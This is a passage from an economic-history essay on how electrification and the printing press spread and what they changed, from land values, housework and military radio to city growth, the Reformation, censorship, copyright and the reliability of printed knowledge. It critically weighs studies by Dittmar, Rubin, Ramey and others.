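The 24% estimate depends on a bold extrapolation. Having a power plant ten miles closer raised the value of farmland by 0.45% and the share of farms with electricity by only 0.34 percentage points. The estimate assumes that electrification caused the whole increase in land value, which implies that connecting every farm in a county would more than double the value of its land. The true benefit would be much smaller if power plants raised land values even slightly in any other way.

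Among counties that ended up much closer to a power plant, those where most of the change came in the 1930s had 15% more people by 2000 than similar counties where it came later. The two groups had followed similar trends from 1910 to 1930, which makes the result more believable. But some of the extra people would otherwise have lived in the later group, so the country as a whole gained less than 15%. Near cities, early electricity seems to have helped determine which rural areas became suburbs.

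### Housework, jobs and children

Cowan (1976), in *The "Industrial Revolution" in the Home*, uses women's magazines and surveys from the years after the First World War to argue that middle-class American housewives still had plenty of work after they got appliances. Sociologists had assumed that appliances left them with very little to do. Electric irons and washing machines made the work less exhausting, but families also lost their servants. The number of household servants fell from about 1.85 million in 1910 to 1.41 million in 1920, while the number of households rose from 20.3 to 24.4 million. Housewives took over the servants' work and, as standards rose, did more of it. They washed clothes more often, sterilised babies' bottles and drove children to music lessons. In Oregon in 1928, wives in towns, where electricity was much more common, spent 63.4 hours a week on housework, compared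 with 61 for farm wives.

Town and farm households differed in many other ways, so the Oregon figures are weak evidence about electricity. *Time Spent in Home Production in the 20th Century* (Ramey, 2008) uses better data, from diaries in which thousands of women recorded how they spent their days. Its estimates largely support Cowan. Housewives' work at home fell by only about six hours a week between 1900 and 1965, and changes in women's education and in the number and age of their children could account for the whole decline. An influential earlier estimate put the decline at about 42 hours. Ramey traced that estimate partly to a misreading of a table that counted the work of servants and other relatives along with the housewife's own.

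Economic theory also leaves open whether appliances free women for paid work. In Ramey's model, that depends on how easily a household can replace its own time with equipment, which economists measure as an elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, cheaper appliances shift hours from housework to paid jobs. If it is exactly 1, the balance stays the same, and if it is below 1, hours shift from paid jobs to housework.

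Women of prime working age cut their work at home by another 12 hours a week between 1965 and 2005, but most homes had had electricity for decades by then. Before 1965, much of the benefit of electricity may have gone to children. *Infant Health, Women's Fertility, and Rural Electrification in the United States, 1930–1960* (Lewis, 2018) attributes 15 to 19% of the fall in rural infant mortality in those years to electricity, which made it easier to wash clothes, keep food cold and pump water.

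Electricity may have affected women's employment more through the jobs on offer than through the time it saved at home. Vidart, in *Human Capital, Female Employment, and Electricity*, uses an economic model in which electrification creates more work for skilled women, and finds that this explains a quarter of the rise in women's labour force participation between 1880 and 1940. Between 1930 and 1960, electricity in the home took a generation to affect women's employment. Women whose homes gained it were no more likely to take a job at first, but their teenage daughters tended to stay in school, and girls who grew up in electrified homes were more likely to work as adults.

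### Armed forces

Ding and Dafoe tested whether electricity changed armed forces the way economists say it changed industry. They expected many different military uses, a long wait before the most important effects, and indirect gains from more productive factories.

Electricity's military uses ranged from searchlights and telegraphs to radio and the control of ships' guns, and this variety made them hard to foresee. Popular writers around 1900 expected electric rays that would destroy whole armies. Even Bradley Fiske, an American naval officer who invented more than 130 devices, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever". But in the First World War, British radio intelligence broke German ciphers and tracked German ships.

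Radio also fits the prediction of a long wait between invention and full use. Heinrich Hertz demonstrated radio waves in 1888, the British fleet began to carry radio in 1900, and the German air force did not have a complete set of radio equipment until 1938. The United States Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. Acts of Congress, presidential orders and a world war forced the Navy to change.

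The evidence on guns is weaker. Ding and Dafoe measure the delay from an electric motor of 1886, although the British navy had introduced electric firing in the early 1870s. For armies, they use the electrically powered machine guns that General Electric developed in the 1950s, which were a different invention. The length of the delay therefore depends heavily on which devices a researcher picks.

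Britain had 154 military aircraft when the First World War began and was building 30,000 a year by the end. Ding and Dafoe attribute much of such increases indirectly to cheap electricity, but a government at war would have ordered far more aircraft anyway, and they do not separate the two causes.

They compare electricity with submarines, a narrower technology. Russia came fairly close to Britain in submarines but was far behind in electrical communications, and in 1914 the Germans learned Russian marching orders before the Battle of Tannenberg. The contrast supports their claim about the need for a strong civilian industry, because a small group of specialists can be enough for submarines. It also helps rule out general backwardness as the reason for Russia's failure, though they accept that a single case can't establish a rule.

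### The same technology in different places

In 1935, 47.5% of farms in Washington State had electricity, compared with 5.5% in Montana, according to the Northwest Power and Conservation Council. NRECA, the American association of electric cooperatives, puts the share at about 90% in Germany and Japan, and slightly higher in France. The long wait on American farms therefore reflected how far apart farmers lived, what companies expected to earn, and how long the government took to lend money, as well as the technology itself.

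Building power lines is not always enough either. Masselus and colleagues (2024) followed 41 rural communities in Rwanda for up to ten years after the grid arrived. Almost half the households still had no connection, and those that did used little electricity and did not use more over time. Lewis and Severnini suspect that credit explains part of the difference, since American farmers could borrow to wire their homes and buy appliances, but they say researchers still need to test this. A forecaster who applied the forty-year factory delay everywhere would predict state regulation later than it came and electricity on American farms earlier than it came, and would have no basis for predicting the low uptake in Rwanda.

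## How printing spread through Europe, and its economic effects

Johannes Gutenberg set up Europe's first press with movable type in Mainz, in western Germany, between 1446 and 1450. By 1500 about 200 cities had presses, and the price of books had fallen by two-thirds. Yet economists have found no sign of an effect from printing in figures for national productivity or income per person. The main evidence that printing affected the economy comes from Dittmar (2011), *Information Technology and Economic Change*, which compares the growth of cities with and without a press.

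### What movable type changed

A scribe had to do the same work for every copy of a book. At 3,000 words a day, one Bible took 136 days, according to figures from the economic historian Gregory Clark that Our World in Data reports. Printers before Gutenberg could carve a page into a block of wood, but they could use the block only for that page. Gutenberg's hand mould let printers cast metal letters quickly, arrange them into a page, and reuse them for the next one. Setting a page took the same skilled work for one copy as for a thousand, and each further copy needed only paper, ink and some time at the press.

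The average cost of a copy therefore fell as the print run grew, much as the average cost of electricity falls when more customers share the same wires. In 1483 the Ripoli press in Florence produced 1,025 copies of a translation of Plato's dialogues for three florins, while a scribe would have made one copy for one florin. Printing was about 340 times cheaper per copy. Even if the press had charged three florins for a run of any size, it would have been cheaper than a scribe for four or more copies.

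Readers never saved that much, presumably because the price of a book also had to cover equipment, paper, transport and unsold copies. A full set of equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Printers also had to buy the paper for a whole run before selling any copies, so most needed a financial backer.

### Prices and output

Dutch book prices, adjusted for inflation, fell by two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and then by about half over the next three centuries. English prices fell by a similar amount in the early decades. How much printing lowered prices is less certain, because Clark found only 32 English price quotes from before 1450. According to Buringh's *Books do not die*, handwritten books were also getting cheaper before Gutenberg, as scribes learned to write faster.

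The standard estimates of output come from Buringh and Van Zanden (2009), in *Charting the "Rise of the West"*. They estimated manuscript output from a sample of surviving copies, corrected for gaps, and printed output by multiplying the number of titles in library catalogues by an average print run. Their totals for Europe, excluding Russia and the Ottoman south-east, are below.

| Century | Manuscripts | Printed books |
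|---|---|---|
| 14th | 2.7 million | none |
| 15th | 5.0 million | 12.6 million |
| 16th | not estimated | 217 million |
| 17th | not estimated | 532 million |
| 18th | not estimated | 984 million |

Presses produced more than twice as many books in about fifty years as scribes did in the whole fifteenth century. But scribes' output had also nearly doubled from the century before, so printers entered a market that was already growing. *Historic trends in book production*, by AI Impacts, a research group that looks for sudden jumps in past technologies, estimates that output doubled every 104 years before printing and every 43 years afterwards. It warns that the manuscript figures are fragile because they depend on many corrections.

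The figures for printed books are probably too low. Buringh and Van Zanden made no allowance for lost books, and they assumed that the average print run rose from 100 copies in the 1450s to 500 in 1500. The Swiss National Museum's *Book Printing in Europe* (2017) gives an average of over 1,000 by about 1500. If the museum is right, output at the end of the century was at least double their estimate.

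The printing press hardly changed between 1500 and 1800, and most of the fall in book prices was over by the early sixteenth century, but book production kept rising for another three hundred years. Cheap books gave people more reason to learn to read, and new readers bought more books, which allowed longer print runs and still lower prices.

### Obstacles for early printers

Casting type was the hardest part of the trade to copy. The metal had to be hard without being brittle and keep its shape as it cooled, which required a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. Gutenberg tried to keep the method secret. When one of his first partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take apart a press at the partner's house so that the heirs could not have it. Almost all the printers who set up presses elsewhere before 1500 were Germans, and most had apprenticed in Mainz or learned from someone who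 had. The first known published account of how to make type appeared in 1540, in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*.

Guilds and governments did little to hold printers back in these decades. Even so, 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities had no press in 1500. Italy had 56 cities with presses, Germany 40 and France 39, but England had only three.

Books were also expensive to transport because they were heavy and could be ruined by damp. In the late sixteenth century, carrying books about 360 kilometres between Lyons and Poitiers added 20% to their price. If readers in Strasbourg wanted a work from Wittenberg, a local printer would usually reprint it instead of ordering a large shipment. People far from the printing centres could go without printed books for a long time. Thomas Platter, who later became a printer, recalled a school of the early 1500s where nobody had a printed book, so the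 teachers had to dictate every text.

Many early printers failed. They had to guess how many copies of a text they could sell, and if they guessed too high, they were left with unsold copies printed on expensive paper. One historian of printing describes some of them as "nomads, trusting to luck to find a backer". Pettegree (2008) writes in *Centre and Periphery in the European Book World* that many of the first print shops were short-lived, and that within two generations a fairly small number of centres dominated production. A map of cities with presses in 1500 therefore makes printing look more firmly established than it was.

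### Cities with and without a press

Dittmar used three catalogues and histories to find 205 cities that had a press at some point between 1450 and 1500. He then matched them to estimates of city populations, which exist for every hundred years. He had to use population as a proxy for prosperity because wage records survive for only a few cities. Population growth is a plausible sign of prosperity because more people died in cities than were born there, so a city could grow only by attracting migrants, who came mainly for work and higher wages.

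In the simplest comparison, the 135 cities with presses grew by 20 percentage points more between 1500 and 1600 than the 319 without. Cities with presses might have differed in other ways, so Dittmar adjusted for size, universities, ports, navigable rivers, political capitals, Roman origins, local institutions and country. After these adjustments, the advantage was 0.19 log points, so a city with a press ended the century about 21% larger than a similar city without one. Between 1400 and 1500, the same cities had no statistically significant growth advantage.

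Printers may still have chosen cities that were already likely to grow. A printer looking for customers in 1480 may have noticed signs of coming growth that historians cannot now measure. To deal with this problem, Dittmar used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects the outcome only by affecting who adopts the technology.

His instrument was distance from Mainz. While only people trained in Mainz knew how to cast type, a city near Mainz was more likely to get a press, whatever its prospects. The method has two steps. In simplified form, they are

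$$P_i = a + b\ln d_i + \text{controls} + u_i$$

$$G_i = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{P}_i + \text{controls} + e_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the distance of city $i$ from Mainz, $P_i$ is 1 if the city had a press by 1500 and 0 if not, and $G_i$ is its growth from 1500 to 1600. The first equation uses distance to predict how likely each city was to get a press. The second uses only this prediction, $\hat{P}_i$, so a printer's hunch about a city cannot influence the result. $\beta$ is the effect of having a press on growth, and $u_i$ and $e_i$ are unexplained variation.

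In round numbers, among 410 cities, a city twice as far from Mainz as another was about 4 percentage points less likely to get a press and grew about 2 points less. If the difference in presses caused the whole difference in growth, then going from no chance of a press to certainty would add about 2 ÷ 0.04 = 50 points to a city's growth.

Dittmar estimates that cities with early presses grew by 0.58 log points more than similar cities. In his abstract, he describes this as growing 60% faster, but the exact conversion is a 78% difference in size by 1600. In his conclusion, he gives a range of 20 to 78 percentage points across methods. The 78% estimate is very imprecise, since its standard error is 0.29 log points and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to more than 200%.

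### Did distance from Mainz matter in other ways?

The estimate is valid only if being near Mainz helped cities grow solely through printing. Dittmar found that cities near Mainz were no more likely to have a university in 1450 and were not significantly larger in 1500. Distance from Mainz was also not significantly related to growth between 1400 and 1500, but only because that estimate is less precise. At −0.05, it is larger in magnitude than the −0.03 for the century after printing. An earlier version of the analysis, which compared cities within the same country, found the opposite sign. These results therefore don't rule out that cities near Mainz were already growing faster before printing.

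Silver mining and new trade links could also explain growth near Mainz. Miners found new silver deposits in Tirol and Saxony in the early 1460s, and the output of Central European mines then grew two- to fivefold (Chilosi and Volckart 2010, *Books or Bullion*). In the same decades, merchants were building new trade links between southern Germany and the Netherlands, most obviously in the Rhineland, where Mainz lies. Dittmar controls for navigable rivers but not for mines or trade routes. If Rhine trade made nearby cities grow after 1500, his method would attribute some of that growth to printing.

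Religion might also explain the link between distance from Mainz and growth, since *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2011) uses the same instrument to study the Reformation. If printing caused religious change, any effect of that change on growth would count as an effect of printing. Dittmar also controlled for distance from Wittenberg, Martin Luther's base, and the link stayed the same.

To see whether Mainz was special, Dittmar repeated the analysis using distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice and Wittenberg as placebos, since none of these cities was the source of printing. None gave a significant result. This is encouraging, but the estimates ranged from −14.25 for Paris to 2.21 for Wittenberg, so they were mostly too erratic to show that the true effect was zero.

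Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, doubts the first step of the method. Presses had reached more than 120 cities in 12 present-day countries by 1480, so Zhao sees no reason why distance from Mainz should still have limited access to printing in 1500. Because nearby places tend to resemble each other, distance from almost anywhere can look important. Zhao took an earlier study of which German cities became Protestant and replaced distance from Wittenberg with distance from 25 other places. Distance was statistically significant for 24 of them, including Trier, Karl Marx's birthplace.

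Zhao also ran simulations in which an outcome depended only on distance from one randomly chosen point, then tested whether distance from a different point predicted it. Distance from the wrong point was statistically significant in 94% of trials. The simulations are somewhat unfair to studies like Dittmar's because they leave out random noise, which would make false results less likely to appear significant, but the warning about nearby places still applies.

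One of Dittmar's results supports his account of the trade secret. Among German-speaking cities that still had no press in 1517, those closer to Mainz were no longer more likely to get one by 1600. Knowledge of how to cast type was spreading by 1517, so distance from Mainz should have stopped mattering if it had mattered because of the secret. This result does not rule out an effect of Rhine trade on growth.

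A later study, Dittmar's *New media, firms, ideas, and growth* (2013), avoids the problem of distance. It followed more than 7,000 printing firms and examined what happened when the head of a firm died early. The firm's output fell, but new competitors entered and existing ones expanded, so the city as a whole printed more. Dittmar used these changes to estimate the effect of printing on population, and again found a link with growth. An epidemic could kill a printer and shrink the city at the same time, but that would make the estimated effect of printing too small. The study makes it more likely that printing helped cities grow, though the adjusted comparison's figure of about 21% still seems a safer guide to the size of the effect than 60%.

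### Ports and merchants' manuals

Almost all of the advantage came from ports. In a set of 202 cities with complete population figures, ports with a press had an estimated advantage of 1.39 log points between 1500 and 1600, enough to make a city four times as large as it would otherwise have been. In other cities, the estimate was only 0.10 and not statistically significant. The set includes just 16 ports with presses, so a few unusual cities could have affected the port estimate. However, leaving out England, and therefore London, did not change the overall results.

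Ports' prospects do not seem to have attracted printers. Only 36% of the ports had a press by 1500, compared with 43% of other cities, and important ports such as Bordeaux and Marseilles had none.

Dittmar's explanation is that people learned how to trade from printed books. A merchant dealing with distant cities had to convert currencies, calculate interest and divide profits among partners. From the 1480s, printers produced many textbooks called commercial arithmetics, which covered these skills through worked problems. The first known example, the *Treviso Arithmetic* of 1478, was addressed to young people who looked forward to "mercantile pursuits". Luca Pacioli published the first printed description of double-entry bookkeeping in 1494, and merchants' manuals then spread the method. Some manuals also had tables for interest and tariffs, so merchants didn't have to do the calculations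 themselves. Printers issued hundreds of these works between 1480 and 1550.

Such books would have been most useful where merchants could ship goods cheaply, which fits the result for ports. The benefits could stay local because books were expensive to move and because printers' workshops brought together scholars, merchants and craftsmen who had seldom worked with one another. The 2011 study does not directly measure how much the manuals contributed, but the later study found that local access to them was particularly associated with growth.

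The manuals cannot explain all of printing's economic effects, though. The economic historians Chilosi and Volckart left them out of a study of Central European money markets because printers in the region published too few before the 1520s. They compared the price of gold in silver between pairs of cities, since merchants who know about a gap will trade on it until it closes. Cities with presses had smaller gaps, and the effect of printing was comparable to that of the mining boom. Chilosi and Volckart attribute this mainly to cheaper information, such as news-sheets that reported exchange rates, forgeries and wars. They also found that university cities became better connected than others only after presses arrived.

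### Why national productivity hardly moved

Clark concluded in 2001 that printing's effect on the whole economy was "unmeasurably small". Clark's *The Industrial Revolution* (2014) puts growth in efficiency close to zero until about 1800, even in the most successful economies. In *Creative Destruction or Destructive Creation* (2020), Mokyr also writes that innovation barely affected growth before the Industrial Revolution, although the press put scribes and copyists out of work.

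Part of the reason is that books were a tiny part of the economy. When one industry becomes more productive, the direct gain for the country is roughly

$$\text{national gain} \approx s \times \ln(k)$$

where $s$ is the industry's share of national spending and $k$ is how many times more productive it became. Clark estimated that book-making became 20 times more productive in the two centuries after Gutenberg. Suppose that books made up 0.2% of spending. The national gain is then 0.002 × 3.0, or 0.6% over two hundred years, which no historical record could detect.

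This calculation counts only the savings on books. Dittmar studies the effects of what people did with the books, which should also appear in national productivity if they were large enough. But his 135 cities with presses had only about 3.2 million inhabitants in 1500, while most Europeans lived in the countryside. Some of the growth in these cities may also have come at the expense of other places. Dittmar calculates that printing accounted for 18 to 68% of European city growth in the sixteenth century, but this assumes that cities with presses did not draw migrants away from cities without them.

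Population growth could also hide the gains in figures for income per person. In Clark's (2000) *Too Much Revolution*, English wages before 1650 fall whenever population rises, so better techniques could have increased the population instead of income per person. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a more productive economy should have supported more people at the same wage, and Clark finds no such change before 1650. However, his evidence is from England, which had presses in only three cities by 1500, so it is a poor test of printing's early effects.

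Dittmar and Clark can therefore both be right. Dittmar compares the puzzle to Solow's remark about computers. But productivity in American factories surged after about forty years of electric power, whereas English productivity growth did not rise sharply until around 1800, some 350 years after Gutenberg. By then, too much else had changed for anyone to say how much of the rise was due to printing.

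## How printing changed religion, censorship and learning

Printing's effects on institutions are easier to see than its effects on national productivity, but they appeared over more than two and a half centuries. The table shows years elapsed since about 1450, when Gutenberg's press was running in Mainz.

| Date | Change | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| 1517 | Martin Luther attacks the sale of indulgences in his Ninety-five Theses | 67 |
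| 1555 | The Peace of Augsburg lets German princes choose between Catholicism and Lutheranism | 105 |
| 1559 | The papacy issues the first Roman Index of forbidden books | 109 |
| 1665 | The first scientific journals appear in Paris and London | 215 |
| 1710 | A British statute gives authors copyright | 260 |

Each of these changes also depended on something besides the press. The settlement of 1555 came only after a war between the emperor and Protestant princes. The Index was a response to Protestantism, scientific journals needed scientific societies and a reliable postal service, and the copyright statute followed the collapse of an older licensing system. Other changes came much sooner than the table suggests. German cities began passing laws to reform their churches and schools in the 1520s, less than ten years after Luther's theses.

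### Printers before and after Luther

The Catholic Church was the early printers' most reliable customer. According to Pettegree's *Print and the Reformation*, half of all books published between 1450 and 1520 were biblical texts, sermons, service books or devotional works. Printers most wanted orders for indulgences, certificates the Church gave to donors that promised to reduce the punishment for their sins. An indulgence took up one side of one sheet, and the Church paid cash for the whole batch. In 1515 several of Germany's leading printers worked on the indulgence campaign that provoked Luther, a professor at the small university of Wittenberg, and four years later they were printing Luther's writings.

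Luther gave printers something new to sell. In the three years after his theses, he published 65 original works, many of them in German and about half of them less than eight pages long. A printer who received one copy of such a pamphlet could reset it and have copies on sale in two days. By April 1521, when Luther appeared before the imperial assembly at Worms, printers had published 615 editions of his works. Wittenberg's printers produced 123 books between 1502 and 1516, and at least 2,721 between 1517 and 1546.

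Pettegree argues that the natural affinity between print and Protestantism is "far more often assumed than demonstrated", and that people had to create the connection. Luther persuaded a Leipzig printer to send his son to Wittenberg with better type. The painter Lucas Cranach then designed title pages that made Luther's name easy to spot on a bookseller's stall. *The Protestant Reformation and Language Choice in the Holy Roman Empire* (Binzel, Link and Ramachandran, 2023) found that religious printing in German rose sharply right after 1517 in Catholic cities as well as Protestant ones, and that printing on other subjects followed a similar pattern. Someone who studied printers' order books in 1510 would probably have expected the press to strengthen the Church.

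### Did a press make a city more likely to turn Protestant?

Earlier reformers without a press had made many of the same complaints as Luther and failed. The Church burned the Prague preacher Jan Hus in 1415. His followers set up rival churches in Bohemia, but their influence never spread beyond it. The contrast suggests that the press helped Luther, but he also had the protection of a powerful prince, so it cannot show how much the press contributed.

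In a 2014 article, Rubin tried to measure printing's contribution to the Reformation by comparing cities that had a press by 1500 with cities that did not. In the first draft, from January 2011, Rubin directly compared larger cities in the Holy Roman Empire, the loose federation of German and neighbouring territories, and found almost no difference. Of those with a press, 55.2% became Protestant, against 54.7% of those without. However, printers preferred cities with bishops and universities, where many people could read. These cities may also have been slower to abandon the Church, which would hide any effect of printing.

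Rubin therefore used the same instrumental variable as Dittmar, distance from Mainz. After predicting from this distance how likely each city was to have a press, he estimated, in simplified form,

$$\Pr(R_{it}=1)=\Phi(\alpha+\beta\hat{P}_i+\text{controls})$$

Here $R_{it}$ is 1 if city $i$ was Protestant in year $t$, and $\hat{P}_i$ is the predicted chance that the city had a press. The function $\Phi$, which comes from the normal distribution, converts the sum in brackets into a probability. The controls include population, universities, bishops, self-government and distance from Wittenberg. Rubin also ran a simpler version that uses whether the city actually had a press. The table gives the difference a press made to the probability of being Protestant, in percentage points.

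| Draft and method | By 1530 | By 1560 | By 1600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2011, actual presses | 5 | 8.8 | not significant |
| May 2012, actual presses | not significant | 9.4 | 11.0 |
| May 2012, presses predicted from distance | 52.1 | 43.6 | 28.7 |

The abstract of the first draft uses distance from Mainz to estimate that cities with a press were 19 percentage points more likely to be Protestant by 1560. The abstract of the published article gives "at minimum 29 percentage points" by 1600. The figures differ partly because they refer to different years, but the estimate for 1560 also rose, from 19.5 points in the first draft to 43.6 in the revision of May 2012.

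Rubin had changed the sample, the controls and the statistical method. The first draft covered cities in the Empire with at least 5,000 inhabitants. The 2012 revision covered central and western Europe. It included small towns that had a press, but included those without one only if they reached 5,000 people before 1800. It also added controls for region and for distance from Zürich, where Huldrych Zwingli led a separate Protestant movement.

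The change of method may matter most. The equation above suits a cause that varies smoothly, such as the number of books in a city, but a city either had a press or did not. Rubin's first draft used a bivariate probit, which is meant for yes-or-no causes. When Rubin applied it to the 2012 data as a check, the results were weaker, and the estimate for 1600 became negative, though not statistically significant. The phrase "at minimum" therefore seems too strong.

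The early effect also depends entirely on using distance from Mainz as an instrument for printing. If pamphlets started the Reformation, the press should have mattered most by 1530, yet the 2012 comparison of actual presses finds no significant effect for that year. Rubin attributes this to the Church's influence, which at first held back reform in many printing cities. This is plausible, but it requires distance from Mainz to have been connected with religion only through printing, and Zhao's doubts about such measures apply here too. The 2012 revision also found no link between distance from Mainz and city growth in the sixteenth century. Dittmar had found one, and his estimate of printing's effect on growth depends on it.

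A press probably made a city more likely to turn Protestant. An effect of around ten percentage points is fairly easy to defend for 1560, but one of fifty points for 1530 is much harder to defend. In every instrumental-variable estimate, the effect of an early press weakens over the century. Rubin attributes this to politics, the Catholic revival and the spread of presses to more cities.

### Princes, students and wars

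Most people in 1520 could not read, so printed ideas usually reached them through other people. Preachers repeated what they found in pamphlets, and people read pamphlets aloud in inns and workshops. Students also spread ideas. *Causes and consequences of the Protestant Reformation* (Becker, Pfaff and Rubin, 2016), a survey of the research, describes a study by Hyojoung Kim and Steven Pfaff of where German towns sent their students between 1517 and 1522. Towns with many students at Wittenberg or Basel, the reformers' universities, were much more likely to turn Protestant. Ties to the Catholic universities of Cologne and Louvain lowered the odds by 41%.

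In many places, a prince decided whether to introduce Protestantism. In *Adopting a new religion*, the economist Davide Cantoni found that a prince was more likely to do so if neighbouring princes already had. When the share of such neighbours rose by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation, the chance of adoption in the next period rose by 17 percentage points. The Catholic emperor might punish a prince who converted alone, so it was safer to convert after powerful neighbours had. Cantoni concludes that princes' calculations mattered more than whether people had heard of the new creed. This is compatible with the evidence on presses, since printing could create support for reform that a prince then allowed or suppressed.

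The emperor, Charles V, also faced the Ottomans. The economist Murat Iyigun estimates that Ottoman conquests reduced the number of new conflicts among Europeans by about 25%. The Ottoman threat diverted money and soldiers for long enough that Protestantism became hard to remove. Charles defeated the Protestant princes in 1547, but a revolt of German princes forced him to flee in 1552.

The settlement of 1555 mostly let rulers choose a religion and impose it on their subjects. Printing may have spread a dispute about who had authority over belief, but princes and an emperor with armies settled it. Protestantism was popular in what is now Belgium, but Spain suppressed it. Cologne stayed Catholic, although it was among the most productive German printing centres of the late fifteenth century.

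### Competition between printers

Some cities had one printer and others had several, and *New media and competition* (Dittmar and Seabold, 2019) studied whether competition between printers mattered. A printer with no competitor often depended on work from the city council, and most councils at first opposed reform. In cities with several printers, one usually had the council's contract, and the others had less to lose by printing Luther. Many printers would work for either side. One in Erfurt published both Luther and the papal decree condemning him, and in Strasbourg even a committed Catholic printed Protestant works.

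To measure this, the two economists had to classify thousands of publications, many by authors whose religion nobody had recorded. They trained a statistical model on the titles used by 225 known Catholics and 234 known Protestants. Sixteenth-century titles were long enough to contain clues, such as "the young Christians", which was typical of Protestant titles, and "sacrament of the altar", which was typical of Catholic ones. The model identified an author's religion correctly 86% of the time.

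*New Media and Market Structure*, a 2017 draft, reports detailed results for 191 German-speaking cities. Among cities in the same region that had printing before 1517, those with two or more printers produced about 265 more Protestant publications by 1554 than those with only one. The difference for Catholic publications was about three and was not statistically significant.

Lively cities might have attracted both more printers and more Protestants. To address this, Dittmar and Seabold used printers' deaths between 1508 and 1517, much as Dittmar had used printers' deaths in his work on city growth. They estimate that one extra printer led to about 134 more Protestant publications and 56 more Catholic ones. Both figures are statistically significant, so competition seems to have increased religious printing in general. In the draft, they acknowledge that there is weaker evidence that competition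 favoured Protestants in particular.

In the same study, Dittmar and Seabold connect printing to city laws that reformed worship, set up public schools and paid for services the Church had once provided. Before 1517, the cities that later passed such laws and those that did not were printing similar religious works, but their output diverged in the 1520s. A city whose Protestant output between 1518 and 1521 was one standard deviation higher was 6 to 9 percentage points more likely to pass a law by 1554. Dittmar and Seabold present this figure as a correlation, and it is not statistically significant in one of their four versions of the estimate. They report that evidence from printers' deaths also supports a causal effect.

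An effect of this size means other causes explain most of the variation, but it suggests that printing's influence depended on the market for printing as well as the technology. About 40% of European cities with printing had only one printing firm.

### Schools and the secular economy

Luther wanted every Christian to read the Bible, which required schools. Becker and colleagues report that fewer than 55% of the cities that became mainly Protestant put public education and similar services into law. The cities with such laws later produced and attracted more people who appear in the standard dictionary of German biography. Conversion without such a law seems to have done less for learning.

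Some differences between Protestant and Catholic areas lasted for centuries. In 1871, the literacy rate in entirely Protestant counties of Prussia was 8 percentage points higher than in entirely Catholic ones. The economists Sascha Becker and Ludger Woessmann trace this to Luther's emphasis on reading, and they found more schooling in Protestant areas as early as 1816, before Prussia industrialised. However, they use distance from Wittenberg as an instrument for Protestantism, and it has the same weakness as distance from Mainz.

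*Reallocation and Secularization* (Cantoni, Dittmar and Yuchtman, 2017) found that the Reformation also moved people and money in Germany out of the religious sector and into the secular one. The Reformation's leaders did not want this, as they hoped to make religion more important.

### Censorship and copyright

The Church had tried to control printing long before the Index. In the 1480s the archbishop of Mainz ordered printers to seek approval for translations into German, and in 1515 Pope Leo X required official approval for every new book. These rules did little to stop Luther. The assembly at Worms banned his works throughout the Empire in 1521, but it relied on cities and princes to enforce the ban, and many were unwilling.

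Printing made censorship harder, but it also prompted the Church to build a more permanent system of censorship. Pope Paul IV's Index of 1559 listed books and authors that Catholics were not allowed to read. It was so severe that the Church issued a milder version five years later, and the Church kept updating the list until the twentieth century. The Index mattered most where governments helped to enforce it. Cranach's title pages advertised Luther's name because that sold books in Wittenberg. Where rulers persecuted Protestants, Pettegree explains, the same kind of title page could put a bookseller or an owner in mortal danger, so printers had to disguise what they were selling.

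Copyright in England grew partly out of censorship. In 1557 the Crown gave a London guild, the Stationers' Company, control over most printing. The company helped the government find forbidden books, and in return its members could register a title to stop other members from printing it. Parliament let the licensing law lapse in 1695, and the booksellers lost much of their protection against cheap reprints. They spent years asking for a new law, much as Chicago's gas companies later did.

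The statute of 1710 gave booksellers less than they wanted. It made the author the first owner of a new work and limited ownership to 14 years, with another 14 if the author was still alive. Booksellers went on claiming a permanent right until the House of Lords rejected it in 1774. People had noticed the problem of copying long before the statute, and Venice granted a printer exclusive rights in 1469. The long delay in the 260 years between Gutenberg and the statute was in moving from favours and guild rules to a general law that recognised authors.

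### Did print make knowledge more reliable?

Historians disagree most about what the press did for learning. In *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, Elizabeth Eisenstein argued that the press mattered most because it made texts fixed and standard. Scribes introduced new errors whenever they copied a book, so texts tended to get worse over time. A printed edition gave readers in distant cities nearly the same words, tables and diagrams. They could compare what they read, write to the printer about mistakes, and expect a better second edition, so knowledge could accumulate. Eisenstein's examples include the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who as a student could compare printed tables based on Ptolemy with others based on Copernicus and see that neither matched what he saw in the sky.

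Adrian Johns argued in *The Nature of the Book* (1998), a study centred on seventeenth-century London, that nothing in the press itself made texts fixed or trustworthy. Printers often corrected pages during a print run and bound the old and new sheets together, so copies of the same edition differed. Pirates reprinted books carelessly and put false names on title pages. Readers of a scientific book could not be sure that its supposed author had written or approved it. In 1712 Isaac Newton and Edmond Halley published John Flamsteed's star catalogue without his consent, and Flamsteed later obtained most of the copies and burned them.

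Johns argues that readers came to trust print because people worked to make it trustworthy. The Stationers' register recorded who had the right to a text, and guild members punished colleagues who broke the rules. The Royal Society, founded in London in 1660, chose its own printers and kept records of who had reported a discovery first. Its secretary, Henry Oldenburg, started the *Philosophical Transactions* in March 1665, two months after the *Journal des sçavans* began in Paris. Regular, dated issues made it easier to settle who had found something first. The journals did not begin with modern peer review, and the Royal Society only assigned a committee to select papers in 1752.

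The timing fits Johns's account better. If reliability came directly from the press, it should have appeared within a few decades of 1450, well before journals or copyright existed. But Eisenstein was comparing print with manuscripts, and even an imperfect edition of 500 copies made it much easier for distant readers to discuss the same text. The institutions Johns describes were also needed only because there were so many printed books to check.

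The dispute matters less for the Reformation than for science, because a pamphlet could win converts despite the printer's mistakes, while an astronomer needed the right numbers. Johns found that scribes remained important for more than a century after Gutenberg, but Rubin argues that the reformers benefited from how quickly a press could make copies, which did not depend on scribes disappearing. This may be why printing affected religion so much earlier than the organisation of science.

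Drimmer objects to an even broader claim, that printing "democratized knowledge". A press is useless without paper, roads, ships and readers, and businessmen would not have paid for the first presses without an existing market of people who could read. Drimmer also thinks that not everything printed is knowledge, and that it is misleading to call cheaper books democracy, because whether wider ownership of a product helps democracy depends on the product.

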